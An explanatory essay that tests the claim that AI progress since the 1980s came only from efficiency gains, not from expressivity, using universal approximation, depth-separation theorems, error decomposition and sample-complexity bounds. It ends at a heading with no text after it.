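# Expressivity and efficiency as explanations of progress in AI

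## The claim that only efficiency has changed, and how to test it

Expressivity and efficiency are two explanations of why artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve. The expressivity of a type of model is the set of functions it can represent at some setting of its adjustable numbers, whether or not anyone knows how to find that setting. Efficiency concerns how much data, arithmetic or memory a system needs to reach a given level of performance. A new design is more expressive if it can do something that older designs could not do at any size, and more efficient if it needs fewer resources to do something an older design could also have done.

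According to a simple argument, nearly all the progress in AI since the 1980s has come from gains in efficiency rather than expressivity.

### Networks, parameters, training and loss

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long formulas built from many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function (the "non-linearity") to the total and passes the output to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters. A unit with 100 inputs needs about 200 arithmetic operations, half multiplications and half additions. Each operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a system's compute is the total number of FLOPs it uses.

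In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton built a very small neural network that learned facts about family trees, which he described to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning*. Each fact had three terms: a person, a relationship and a second person. The network turned each of the first two terms into a list of six numbers, combined the lists in a middle layer, and predicted the third term. Hinton trained it on 104 facts and kept 8 for testing. Nobody specified what the six numbers should stand for, but after training Hinton could read them as features such as a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family. Today's language models predict the next piece of text on the same principle, with many more layers and trillions of examples.

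Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a network that predicts words, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11. In gradient descent, the training program calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers it. Backpropagation finds all those directions efficiently by starting at the last layer and working backwards using the chain rule of calculus. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* stresses how small each adjustment is and how many examples it takes to produce an accurate model.

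This procedure is not guaranteed to find the best possible setting. Whether it finds a good one in feasible time is a separate property called trainability.

### The argument and the people near it

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Types of model that researchers had decades ago can represent, at some size and some setting of their parameters, the functions that today's systems compute.
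2. What has changed since then is the cost of finding such a setting and of running the resulting model.
3. So the gains are not new in kind. The older models would have delivered them, given enough resources.

The best-known support for the first premise is the universal approximation theorem. According to the theorem, a network with a single middle layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, if the layer is wide enough. The weak point is the step from this premise to the conclusion, because a good setting of the weights can exist without the old training methods being able to find it, even with more data and compute.

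People can draw two further conclusions from the argument. The first is that progress is less impressive than it looks. This is mostly a judgement about what deserves credit, and it is hard to see what measurement would refute it. The second is that forecasters should track only cost and ignore new designs. This is an empirical claim, and it holds only if there is a single cost to track and the saving from a new method stays roughly the same as systems grow. The researchers quoted below all hold views close to some part of the argument, but in these quotations they do not go as far as the second conclusion.

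Hinton comes closest to making this claim about neural networks. After the successes of the mid-1980s, Hinton told Mitchell, researchers believed they had solved everything, and in hindsight they had: "It's just we needed more data and more compute." But Hinton added almost immediately that better kinds of unit helped, as did better ways of stopping a network from memorizing its examples, and that transformers, the design behind current language models, "had to be invented to make it really efficient". Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo credit Hinton with a similar list of four reasons for the earlier failures: labeled data sets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers set the initial weights badly, and they used the wrong non-linearity. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, likewise told Communications of the ACM that the method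 LeCun was then using to train networks worked well given "very fast machines and very large datasets".

Hinton's four reasons do not include an inability of the old networks to represent a solution, so the list fits the first premise. But two of the four are about trainability, and the list does not settle whether a large enough computer would have made up for badly chosen initial weights. The list is also testimony rather than experimental evidence. Hinton's students won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of about 15%, while the best rival systems had stalled near 25%. Because the students had changed several things together, their result alone does not show how much of the gain came from scale. They used graphics processors, a much larger data set, a different non-linearity, and a technique called dropout, which Hinton credits with about one percentage point.

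Marcus Hutter has made a much more general claim. Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that chooses its actions to maximize its expected total reward in any computable environment, including environments it knows nothing about at the start. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter wrote that the theory had reduced the AI problem to "(mere) computational questions", and Hutter (2016), in *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents*, still described the achievement in nearly those terms. Other papers qualify the claim. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) puts the word "solution" in quotation marks and calls AIXI a formal definition more than an algorithm. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) adds that ignoring computation time does not make AI trivial. Perfect chess would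 become trivial, since a program could search every line of play, but driving a car would not, because nobody has stated precisely what problem a driver solves. Hutter's claim is about how to define the AI problem, and AIXI was never an older system that only needed faster hardware, so the claim gives the argument about progress less support than the phrase "mere computational questions" suggests.

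François Chollet starts from something like the first premise but reaches nearly the opposite of the conclusion that progress is unimpressive. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) imagines a table that stores situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. Given unlimited training data, such a table can "solve" any video game, but it generalizes only as far as its built-in notion of similarity allows, however much data is added. Chollet infers that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce it with enough data or enough hand-coded knowledge. He instead defines intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the test differs from the training. On this definition, gains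 in efficiency may be the only progress that counts.

Chollet's definition compares how well systems use the same prior knowledge and experience, and it leaves out the number of FLOP. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), which develops the same idea, assumes unlimited computing resources. So a model could come to need a thousand times less compute to run with no gain in intelligence in this sense. In 2019 Chollet also judged that the deep learning systems of the time resembled the lookup scheme just described, but allowed that later methods might generalize more strongly. The evidence cited included a program for the game Dota 2 that had trained on 45,000 years of play and that ordinary players learned to beat within days. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different objection, that Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI, consists of one class of abstract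 puzzle and so may measure aptitude for such puzzles rather than general intelligence.

Campaigners have also used the first premise as a reason to expect more from AI. Rational Animations' video *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?* (2025), made with the advocacy group ControlAI, displayed the universal approximation theorem while the narrator said that a sufficiently large model should be able to do any intellectual task that humans can. One viewer replied that polynomials and sums of sine waves are universal approximators too, and that the theorem has no bearing on how well a learner generalizes from its examples. A member of the video's team later agreed that the criticism was broadly correct, but the script's main author did not.

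The viewer was right that universal approximation is poor evidence that networks will succeed. Mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century that a polynomial of high enough degree can closely follow any continuous curve on an interval, and nobody took this as a sign that machines would soon write essays. Universal approximation is equally poor evidence that the success of networks is nothing new.

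### Three places where error comes from

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, give a more exact way to say what an older system lacked. They compare a trained model with the best possible predictor for the task, and split the difference in expected loss into three parts that add up exactly:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

| Part | The gap it measures | What it corresponds to |
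|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | From the best possible predictor to the best one the model type can represent | Expressivity |
| Estimation error | From there to the one that fits the available examples best | Data |
| Optimization error | From there to the one that training actually returned | Trainability and compute |

As a simple example, suppose that *y* is the square of *x*, with *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the model can only represent straight lines. The best line is *y* = *x* − 1/6, and its average squared error is 1/180, or about 0.0056. This is approximation error, which no amount of data or compute will remove. Fitting the line to ten points will give a slightly different line, and the extra error is estimation error. If the fitting program stops early, it adds optimization error.

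The three parts of the error trade off against each other. A larger family of functions lowers the approximation error but takes longer to search and tends to raise the estimation error, since more candidates fit the same few examples. More examples lower the estimation error but take longer to process. Bottou and Bousquet therefore treat learning as the problem of choosing the family, the number of examples and the precision of the optimization to minimize total error within the available examples and time. If examples run out first, a developer can optimize as exactly as desired, and beyond that point a faster computer doesn't help. If time runs out first, optimizing less precisely can lower the total error by leaving time to process more examples.

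Their comparison of training methods is a simple example of a pure efficiency gain. Ordinary gradient descent goes through all the examples before each step, while stochastic gradient descent takes a step after a single example chosen at random. The stochastic method is poor at minimizing the loss on a fixed set of examples, because ten times the precision takes about ten times as many steps, whereas the ordinary method needs only a fixed number of extra steps. But it learns faster, because each step takes so little computation. In their analysis, the time needed to bring the excess error within ε of its minimum grows in proportion to 1/ε for the stochastic method. For ordinary gradient descent, in the least favorable case they consider, it grows as 1/ε² times a logarithmic factor. In that case, halving ε doubles the time for the stochastic method and more than quadruples it for ordinary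 gradient descent.

Both methods search the same family of functions, so their expressivity is identical, but the efficiency gain grows as the target becomes stricter. These results are upper bounds, and they cover models that are linear in their parameters and have a convex loss, which excludes neural networks. They are enough to show that a change in training efficiency alone need not be a constant-factor improvement.

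In practice, researchers also can't measure the three parts directly from a finished language model, because nobody knows the best possible predictor. They have to hold two parts roughly constant and vary the third.

### Two extremes of efficiency

There are also several kinds of efficiency. A system can be efficient in its use of training compute, compute per answer, memory or examples, and a system that is very efficient in one of these ways can be very inefficient in another.

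A lookup table does almost no computation to produce an answer. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson uses one against the claim that no computer could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a program from a person by conversation. He limits the conversation to 10²⁰ bits, which is generous because people decide quickly whether they are talking to a person. A finite table could list every possible conversation up to that length and, beside each, what a particular person would say next. A computer with this table would pass the test with a single retrieval per reply. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) observes that enough memory can reduce computing to a minimum.

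The table would be too large to store. The number of entries would be a 1 followed by about 3 × 10¹⁹ zeros, whereas Aaronson cites a cosmological limit of roughly 10¹²² bits for any observable process. Even a table of twenty-character messages would be impractical, because the alphabet and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of that length. A plain table also can't generalize to conversations that its maker left out, so whoever fills it must already know every answer.

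Aaronson concludes that anyone who thinks machines cannot pass the test has to argue about resources, for instance by conjecturing that every program able to pass is about as wasteful as the table. A footnote credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with a subtler possibility, that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find. This is again the difference between expressivity and trainability. The argument about progress is weakest here, because an efficient program is useless if nobody can find it.

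Solomonoff induction is at the other extreme, since it needs very few examples but cannot be run at all. Ray Solomonoff's method considers every program that a fixed general-purpose computer could run, discards those whose output contradicts the data so far, and combines the predictions of the rest. A program of *k* bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so short programs have the most influence. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents this weighting as the answer to the old statistical problem of what to believe before seeing any data. AIXI uses Solomonoff induction to predict the consequences of its actions.

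A short calculation shows why it learns so fast. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits generates the data. That program starts with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and never drops out, so the vote always gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The total loss, with logarithms to base 2, therefore never exceeds 1,000 bits, however long the sequence runs, so the predictions eventually become and stay nearly perfect. (Choosing a different computer can shift the 1,000 by a constant.) But the predictions can't be computed exactly, because no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever produce its next symbol. Hutter calls AIXI "only limit-computable", which means that one can write a program whose successive estimates approach the right value, but the user can never know how close they are.

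A claim that efficiency has improved should specify which resource is being used more efficiently. A lookup table and Solomonoff induction can both represent every function one could want, but a lookup table needs too much memory and data to be practical, while Solomonoff induction needs unlimited computation.

### The matching question and compute-equivalent gain

We can test the claim by asking whether the older system could equal the newer one if given some finite multiple of its compute, data or size. We call this the matching question. If no multiple is enough, the gap is one of expressivity, as in the toy case, where the straight line will never match a curve. If some multiple is enough, the gap is one of efficiency, and we then need to find out how large the multiple is and whether it is of compute, data or size.

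A "yes" alone is not very informative, because it applies to the lookup table and to any network that can represent a solution but that gradient descent fails to train. A computer could in principle find that solution by trying every setting of the parameters. For a tiny network of 1,000 parameters, stored at 16 bits each, that means 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ settings, a number with more than 4,800 digits. Calling the difference between that search and a working training method "only efficiency" is correct by the definition, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that more money or time could have made the search practical.

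When the multiple of compute is feasible in practice, researchers can use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a change of method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Suppose an older method reaches a loss of 3.0 after 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP and a newer one reaches it after 2 × 10²⁰. The compute-equivalent gain is 4. If a developer then uses 10²² FLOP with the newer method, and the factor still holds at that size, the result is as good as 4 × 10²² FLOP would have given with the older one. The effective compute is then 4 × 10²² FLOP, the physical training compute multiplied by the gains accumulated since some reference method. A further improvement worth a factor of 3 would bring the accumulated gain to 12 if the two savings multiply, which they do not always do.

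The proviso about size matters because the gain can vary with scale. Suppose the older method needs 9 × 10²² FLOP to reach a loss of 2.5 and the newer one needs 10²². The gain at that loss is 9, compared with 4 before, so no single number describes the improvement. A figure for a scale-dependent gain means little unless it is reported with the compute at which it was measured. If the older method levels off at a loss of 2.6 however much compute it gets, it never reaches 2.5, so there is no factor to report at that loss.

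## Networks with one hidden layer: able to represent almost anything, at a price

Expressivity did limit the earliest neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 has no hidden layer. It is a single unit that adds a constant *b* (the bias) to the weighted sum of its inputs, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, this rule draws a straight line across the plane and outputs 1 on one side and 0 on the other. No line gives the correct outputs for exclusive or (XOR), the function that is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1.

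The proof takes two lines of algebra. XOR has to be 1 at (1,0) and (0,1), and 0 at (0,0) and (1,1). Adding up these conditions in pairs gives:

- *w*₁ + *b* ≥ 0 and *w*₂ + *b* ≥ 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≥ 0
- *b* < 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* < 0

No weights can satisfy both lines, so the answer to the matching question is no. More examples and longer training would not help, and the perceptron can't be enlarged, because with two inputs it has only three adjustable numbers.

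The remedy is a middle layer, usually called a hidden layer. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, build XOR from two hidden units and an output unit. One hidden unit computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1), the other computes OR (1 if at least one input is 1), and the output unit checks that both are on. These weights work:

| Inputs | NAND: 1.5 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≥ 0 | OR: *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0 | Output: NAND + OR − 1.5 ≥ 0 |
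|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden layer maps both inputs that should give 1 to (1,1) and the other two to (1,0) and (0,1), so a straight line can now separate the two groups. The same method works for any fixed number of inputs, though inputs of unlimited length raise a different problem.

### The universal approximation theorem

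In 1989 George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and the trio of Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White independently proved that a network with one hidden layer can represent far more than XOR. They worked with sigmoids, which are S-shaped non-linearities that rise from 0 to 1. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues found the exact condition that the non-linearity must satisfy. Mukherjee and Talukdar state the theorem as follows.

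Let σ be a continuous non-linearity that is not a polynomial. Then for every number of inputs *d*, every continuous function *f* on the cube [0,1]ᵈ and every tolerance ε > 0, there are a width *m* and weights *a*ⱼ, **w**ⱼ and *b*ⱼ such that, at every point **x** of the cube,

| *f*(**x**) − Σⱼ *a*ⱼ σ(**w**ⱼ·**x** + *b*ⱼ) | ≤ ε, where *j* runs from 1 to *m*.

The target function has to be continuous, the domain has to be closed and bounded (it need not be a cube), and the number of inputs stays fixed. The width has no limit; it depends on both *f* and ε, and no single width works for every function.

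The exclusion of polynomial activation functions is another case where expressivity matters. If σ squares its input, every hidden unit computes a quadratic, and a sum of quadratics is also a quadratic, so the network cannot approximate *x*³ closely, however wide it is. Extra layers would help, because the square of a square has degree four.

With a single input, one can prove the theorem by adding up bumps. If each hidden unit jumps from 0 to 1 at a chosen point, subtracting a unit that jumps at 0.4 from one that jumps at 0.3 gives a bump, equal to 1 between those points and 0 elsewhere. The proof divides the interval [0,1] into *N* equal cells and puts over each a bump as high as the target is at the cell's left end. If the target's slope never exceeds *M*, the target changes by at most *M*/*N* within a cell, so *M*/ε cells are enough to keep the error within ε. For *x*², the slope never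 exceeds 2, so 20 cells are enough for an error of at most 0.1. Neighboring bumps share their edges, so 20 units suffice. A steep enough sigmoid is close to a jump, so the argument extends to smooth units.

With several inputs, the obvious way to build a bump uses two hidden layers, one to test a point against each side of a cell and one to check that it passed every test. Sutherland (2025), in the lecture notes *Universal Approximation*, uses only one hidden layer by starting from exponential units. The product of two exponentials is another exponential, so adding or multiplying sums of exponentials gives another such sum, just as adding or multiplying polynomials gives another polynomial. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which generalizes the classical result about polynomials, then shows that these sums can approximate any continuous function. Each exponential depends only on the single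 number **w**·**x**, so a staircase of sigmoids can replace it, as with one input.

The theorem gives no figure for the width and does not cover data, training, or inputs outside the domain. A family of functions this flexible can match any labels on any finite set of points, so a perfect fit to the training examples does not constrain the function's values between them. On training, Sutherland cites a proof that fitting even a single unit of a common type can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

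### How many units it takes to square a number

A chain of straight lines can approximate the curve *y* = *x*². Most theory about such approximations uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU adds one bend, so a chain of *n* straight pieces takes about *n* units.

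Suppose the pieces are equally long and join points on the curve. Over a piece that runs from *p* to *q*, the line lies above the curve by (*x* − *p*)(*q* − *x*). The gap is largest in the middle, where it equals 1/(4*n*²). An error of 0.0001 therefore takes 50 pieces. (Lowering the whole chain slightly would halve the error, so 36 would do.)

Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, reaches that accuracy by folding. The fold *g* rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. Feeding the output of *g* into another copy of *g* gives two teeth, a third copy gives four, and *s* copies give 2ˢ⁻¹. Write *g*ₛ for the result of *s* copies. The approximation starts from the line *y* = *x*, which meets the curve at 0 and 1, and subtracts ever smaller sawtooths:

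*f*ₘ(*x*) = *x* − *g*₁(*x*)/4 − *g*₂(*x*)/16 − … − *g*ₘ(*x*)/4ᵐ

The first subtraction makes the chain meet the curve at 1/2 as well, the second at 1/4 and 3/4, and so on. At *x* = 1/4, *g*₁ is 1/2 and *g*₂ is 1, so *f*₂ = 1/4 − 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16, the curve's exact value. After *m* steps the chain has 2ᵐ pieces and its error is 2^−(2*m*+2). Five steps leave an error of 0.00024 and six leave 0.00006, so six are enough.

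Each fold takes three ReLUs. Yarotsky lets units feed later layers directly, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gets the same result from ordinary layers of at most five units by passing *x* along a spare channel. In Yarotsky's version the sizes compare like this:

| Target error | Units with one hidden layer | Folding steps | Units in the folded network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | about 50 | 6 | 18 |
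| 10⁻⁸ | about 5,000 | 13 | 39 |
| 10⁻¹² | about 500,000 | 19 | 57 |

The saving grows from a factor of about 3 to nearly 9,000, so it depends on scale, as a compute-equivalent gain can. Adding another fold takes three units and has the same effect as doubling the width of the shallow network. Arranging the shallow network's pieces more cleverly would not reduce the saving much, because Yarotsky proved that with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the number of units must grow at least in proportion to 1/√ε for any smooth target that is not linear.

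But this comparison depends on the choice of non-linearity. Two exponential units in one hidden layer can compute (e^0.03*x* + e^−0.03*x* − 2)/0.0009, which differs from *x*² by less than 0.0001 everywhere on [0,1]. However, the output weights exceed 1,000, so they magnify any rounding error. Yarotsky likewise found that deep ReLU networks need roughly as many units as shallow networks of smooth units for smooth functions in general.

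Both approximations can be far off outside the domain. At *x* = 10 the right answer is 100, but the chain of 50 pieces continues along its last line and gives about 18.8, and the folded network gives 10.

### A hundred inputs

The proof by bumps needs one bump per cell. With ten cells along each axis, the grid has 10 cells for one input, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. A grayscale image of 10 by 10 pixels has 100 inputs, so its grid has 10¹⁰⁰ cells, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

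Sutherland notes that no better construction can avoid exponential growth for arbitrary continuous functions. Such a function can take unrelated values in the middle of different cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A network design that can follow all of these values therefore needs a number of adjustable weights that grows exponentially too.

Smoothness helps only if there is a lot of it. If the target's first *n* derivatives are all bounded, the number of units needed grows roughly as ε^(−*d*/*n*). With 100 inputs and an error of 0.1, that is 10¹⁰⁰ for *n* = 1 and 10¹⁰ for *n* = 10, leaving out constants that also depend on *d* and *n*. Adding depth helps little. Yarotsky showed that a fixed ReLU architecture able to approximate all such functions needs at least on the order of ε^(−*d*/(2*n*)) weights at any depth, which would still be 10⁵⁰ for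 *n* = 1. Today's networks have many thousands of inputs, so the functions they compute must be far from typical.

In 1993 Andrew Barron identified one family of functions that avoids the curse of dimensionality. He wrote the target as a mixture of waves and defined a constant *C* by multiplying the strength of each wave by its frequency and adding up the results. For any *m*, some network with one hidden layer of *m* + 1 sigmoid units has an average squared error of at most 4*r*²*C*²/*m* on a ball of radius *r*. The exponent of *m* does not depend on the number of inputs. The bound holds because the target is an average over infinitely many possible units and, as in an opinion poll, a random sample of *m* of them reproduces that average with a squared error that shrinks as 1/*m*.

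The bound can still depend on the number of inputs, *d*, through *C*. For the bell-shaped function exp(−‖**x**‖²/2), *C* is at most √*d*, or 10 for 100 inputs. On a ball of radius 1, the bound then guarantees a typical error of 0.01 with four million units, which is a lot for such a simple function but far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰. For functions with many strong high-frequency waves, *C* can grow exponentially with *d*, which makes the bound useless.

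### Functions that need depth

Other functions take few units in a deep network but extremely many in a shallow one. The simplest is the sawtooth. A deep network needs 60 units to make twenty folds, which produce 2²⁰ straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer would need about a million units to reproduce them, because widening a layer only adds to the number of bends, while feeding one layer into another multiplies it.

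*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) turned this observation into a theorem about networks of any depth. For every whole number *k*, there is a ReLU network with 2*k*³ + 8 layers and 3*k*³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most *k* layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. At *k* = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network needs more than a million units to approximate it that closely. The theorem has little bearing on networks of ordinary depth, because it requires the shallower network to have more units than the deep one only from *k* = 13, when the deep network already has 4,402 layers.

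Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found a function that takes far fewer units to approximate with two hidden layers than with one. Its value depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. With two hidden layers, one layer can add up the squares of the inputs and the next can apply a function to that sum. A width that grows as *d* to the power 4.75 is enough, where *d* is the number of inputs. With one hidden layer, each unit's output varies in only one direction, and the network's error stays above a fixed level unless its width is exponential in *d*. This holds for practically every non-linearity and for weights of any size.

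It is less clear how much this matters for learning. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) extended the gap to a natural function, which indicates whether a point lies inside a given ball. But that function jumps at the ball's surface. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2019) showed that one hidden layer of polynomial width is enough to approximate, to any fixed accuracy, a function of distance that changes no faster than the distance itself. The exponent of that polynomial rises very steeply as the accuracy improves, so the required width can still be very large. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) points to substantial evidence that rapidly oscillating functions such as sawtooths are hard to find by training.

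### Two hidden layers suffice for an exact match

So far, a match has meant a close approximation on a bounded region, but networks can also match some functions exactly everywhere. The functions that ReLU networks can match exactly are the continuous ones made of finitely many flat pieces. Of these, the maximum of *n* numbers needs the most depth. A network can compute it in about log₂ *n* hidden layers by repeatedly pairing the numbers and keeping the larger of each pair, because each round needs only one hidden layer.

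In 2021 Christoph Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that no shallower network would work. *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (2025) refuted this with a construction that needs only about log₃ *n* layers. In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* used a computer search to find networks with two hidden layers that compute the maximum of up to 12 numbers, and conjectured that two layers are always enough. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proved this in October, with AI models contributing parts of the proof. Any ReLU network, however deep, therefore has an exact equivalent with two hidden layers. A single hidden layer of any width cannot exactly compute even the maximum of three numbers.

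For exact equality, adding a second hidden layer increases expressivity, and further layers can only reduce the number of units needed. *Two hidden layers suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives explicit widths for computing the maximum. For ten numbers, the network has 56 units in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second, whereas a tournament needs four hidden layers and about 30 units. Nobody has shown that two hidden layers require so many units, and the best general lower bound, from Safran, is a width of about *n*²/8. For the sawtooth, though, Telgarsky's counting argument proves that removing depth requires exponentially more units.

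These exact constructions also rely on weights that are arbitrary fractions. Computers store weights as binary fractions, and an earlier result that Brunck and colleagues describe implies that networks with such weights need at least log₃ *n* hidden layers, rounded up. With ten numbers that means three. So two hidden layers can compute the maximum of ten numbers exactly in theory, but not with the weights that a computer actually stores. (A close approximation remains possible.)

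### Why universality does not explain the success of networks

For inputs of a fixed size, these results support the first premise of the argument that only efficiency has changed. We have known since 1989 that a large enough neural network can closely approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. Sutherland observes that some network closely approximates the next bit of a very smart person's reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes.

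Polynomials are universal too, and so are many of the methods that networks displaced. These include common kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with each stored example and adding up weighted similarities. Sutherland remarks that people seldom announce that "decision trees can do anything", though it is just as true. Kernel methods even had an advantage in training, because the usual ways of fitting them reliably find the best solution, which is not guaranteed for a network. Universality and reliable training therefore can't explain why networks displaced kernel methods. The explanation has to lie in how many units, examples and operations each method needs for the tasks that people care about, which the theorem does not cover.

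### Whether an exponential gap is a gap in efficiency

An exponential gap in size counts as a gap in efficiency under the matching question, because making the network larger by some finite multiple closes it. Eldan and Shamir instead ask about the expressive power of networks of bounded size, so in their usage the result is about expressivity. The two usages differ in whether they set a size limit before asking what a design can represent.

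How the gap responds to better hardware matters more to a forecaster. If an old design needs 1,000 times as many units as a new one, ten doublings of hardware will close the gap for good. But suppose the old design needs 2ᵈ units for *d* inputs while the new one needs *d*². With a billion units, the old design can handle about 30 inputs, and each doubling adds one more, so reaching 100 inputs would take 70 doublings. The cosmological limit of about 10¹²² bits that Aaronson cites would limit the old design to about 405 inputs, which the new one handles with about 164,000 units.

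Such a gap is by definition a difference in efficiency, as with trying every setting of the weights, but no feasible amount of money or hardware would close it when there are many inputs.

This weakens the argument about progress less than it may seem, because researchers in the 1980s were not confined to one hidden layer. Backpropagation works through any number of layers, and Hinton's family-tree network already had several. Representation is fairly efficient when depth is allowed. According to Sutherland, if a program answers a yes-or-no question about inputs of a fixed length in at most *T* steps, some network of size proportional to *T*² gives the same answers. A program that takes a million steps would need on the order of a trillion units, which is large but not absurd. No one has shown that recognizing images or predicting text is among the functions that shallow networks can't represent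 efficiently. The depth theorems concern functions that mathematicians chose because they could prove something about them. They show that depth can reduce the size of the network needed by an exponential factor, but they don't settle how much of the practical success of deep networks comes from representing functions more compactly, and how much from being easier to train or needing fewer examples.

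## Convolutional and fully connected networks: the same functions from fewer examples

In image recognition, convolutional networks won out over fully connected networks, even though fully connected networks can represent every function that convolutional networks can. This makes image recognition a good place to study the number of examples a network needs separately from what it can represent. In a fully connected network, each unit receives every output of the previous layer. In a convolutional network, each unit receives only a small patch of the image (locality), and units at different positions apply the same weights to their patches (weight sharing). A set of shared weights is called a filter. A filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner of the image responds to a vertical edge anywhere.

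A grayscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 inputs. A fully connected layer that turns them into 1,024 outputs has 1,048,576 weights, while a convolutional layer with a single 3-by-3 filter has nine. The fully connected layer can compute exactly the same function as the convolutional one if each unit's weights are all zero except the nine for its own patch, and those nine values are the same for every unit. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, point out that a wide enough fully connected network can simulate any convolutional network, so expressivity alone can't explain why convolutional networks do better.

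If anything, fully connected networks are more expressive, even though they need more examples. A fully connected network can learn to classify whether a dot is on the left or the right of an image, but many convolutional networks can't, because they average each filter's outputs over the whole image before producing an answer. Apart from effects at the edges, this averaging makes the answer the same wherever the dot is.

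### How many examples a learner needs

The sample complexity of a learner is the number of training examples it needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. For a learner that chooses from a finite set of functions, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove that this many examples are enough:

*m* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here *m* is the number of examples, *H* is the set of functions that the learner considers, and |*H*| is the number of functions in that set. The acceptable error rate on new cases is ε, and the acceptable probability of exceeding it is δ. The bound assumes that the examples are independent random draws from the same source as the new cases, and that some function in *H* is always right. The learner can return any function in *H* that fits all the examples.

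The proof starts with a function whose error rate is above ε. It gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all *m* examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). At most |*H*| functions have an error rate this high, so the probability that any of them fits all *m* examples is below |*H*|e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

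Suppose the inputs are strings of 20 bits, and both ε and δ are 0.01. A parity function picks some of the 20 positions and outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits there are 1. There are 2²⁰ ways to pick the positions, so |*H*| is 1,048,576 and its logarithm is 13.86. The bound is (13.86 + 4.61)/0.01, or about 1,850 examples. By then, any one bad function has a chance of about 9 in a billion of still fitting, which is low enough to rule out a million of them. (If the inputs are uniformly random, 27 examples will do, because two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Gradient descent can still fail to find the right one, which is a problem of trainability.)

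If the learner considers every Boolean function of 20 bits, each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs can get a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^1,048,576 functions. The bound rises to about 73 million examples, nearly 70 times the number of possible inputs. The bound is loose here, but the learner still needs millions of examples. Exactly half of the functions that fit the examples so far output 1 on any given unseen input, so the learner can only guess. To get its error rate down to 1%, it has to have seen about 98% of all inputs, which takes around 4.1 million random draws.

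The larger set contains every parity function, so a learner that uses it can still represent the right one. But the learner needs over 2,000 times as many examples because it rules out no functions in advance.

### VC dimension and no free lunch

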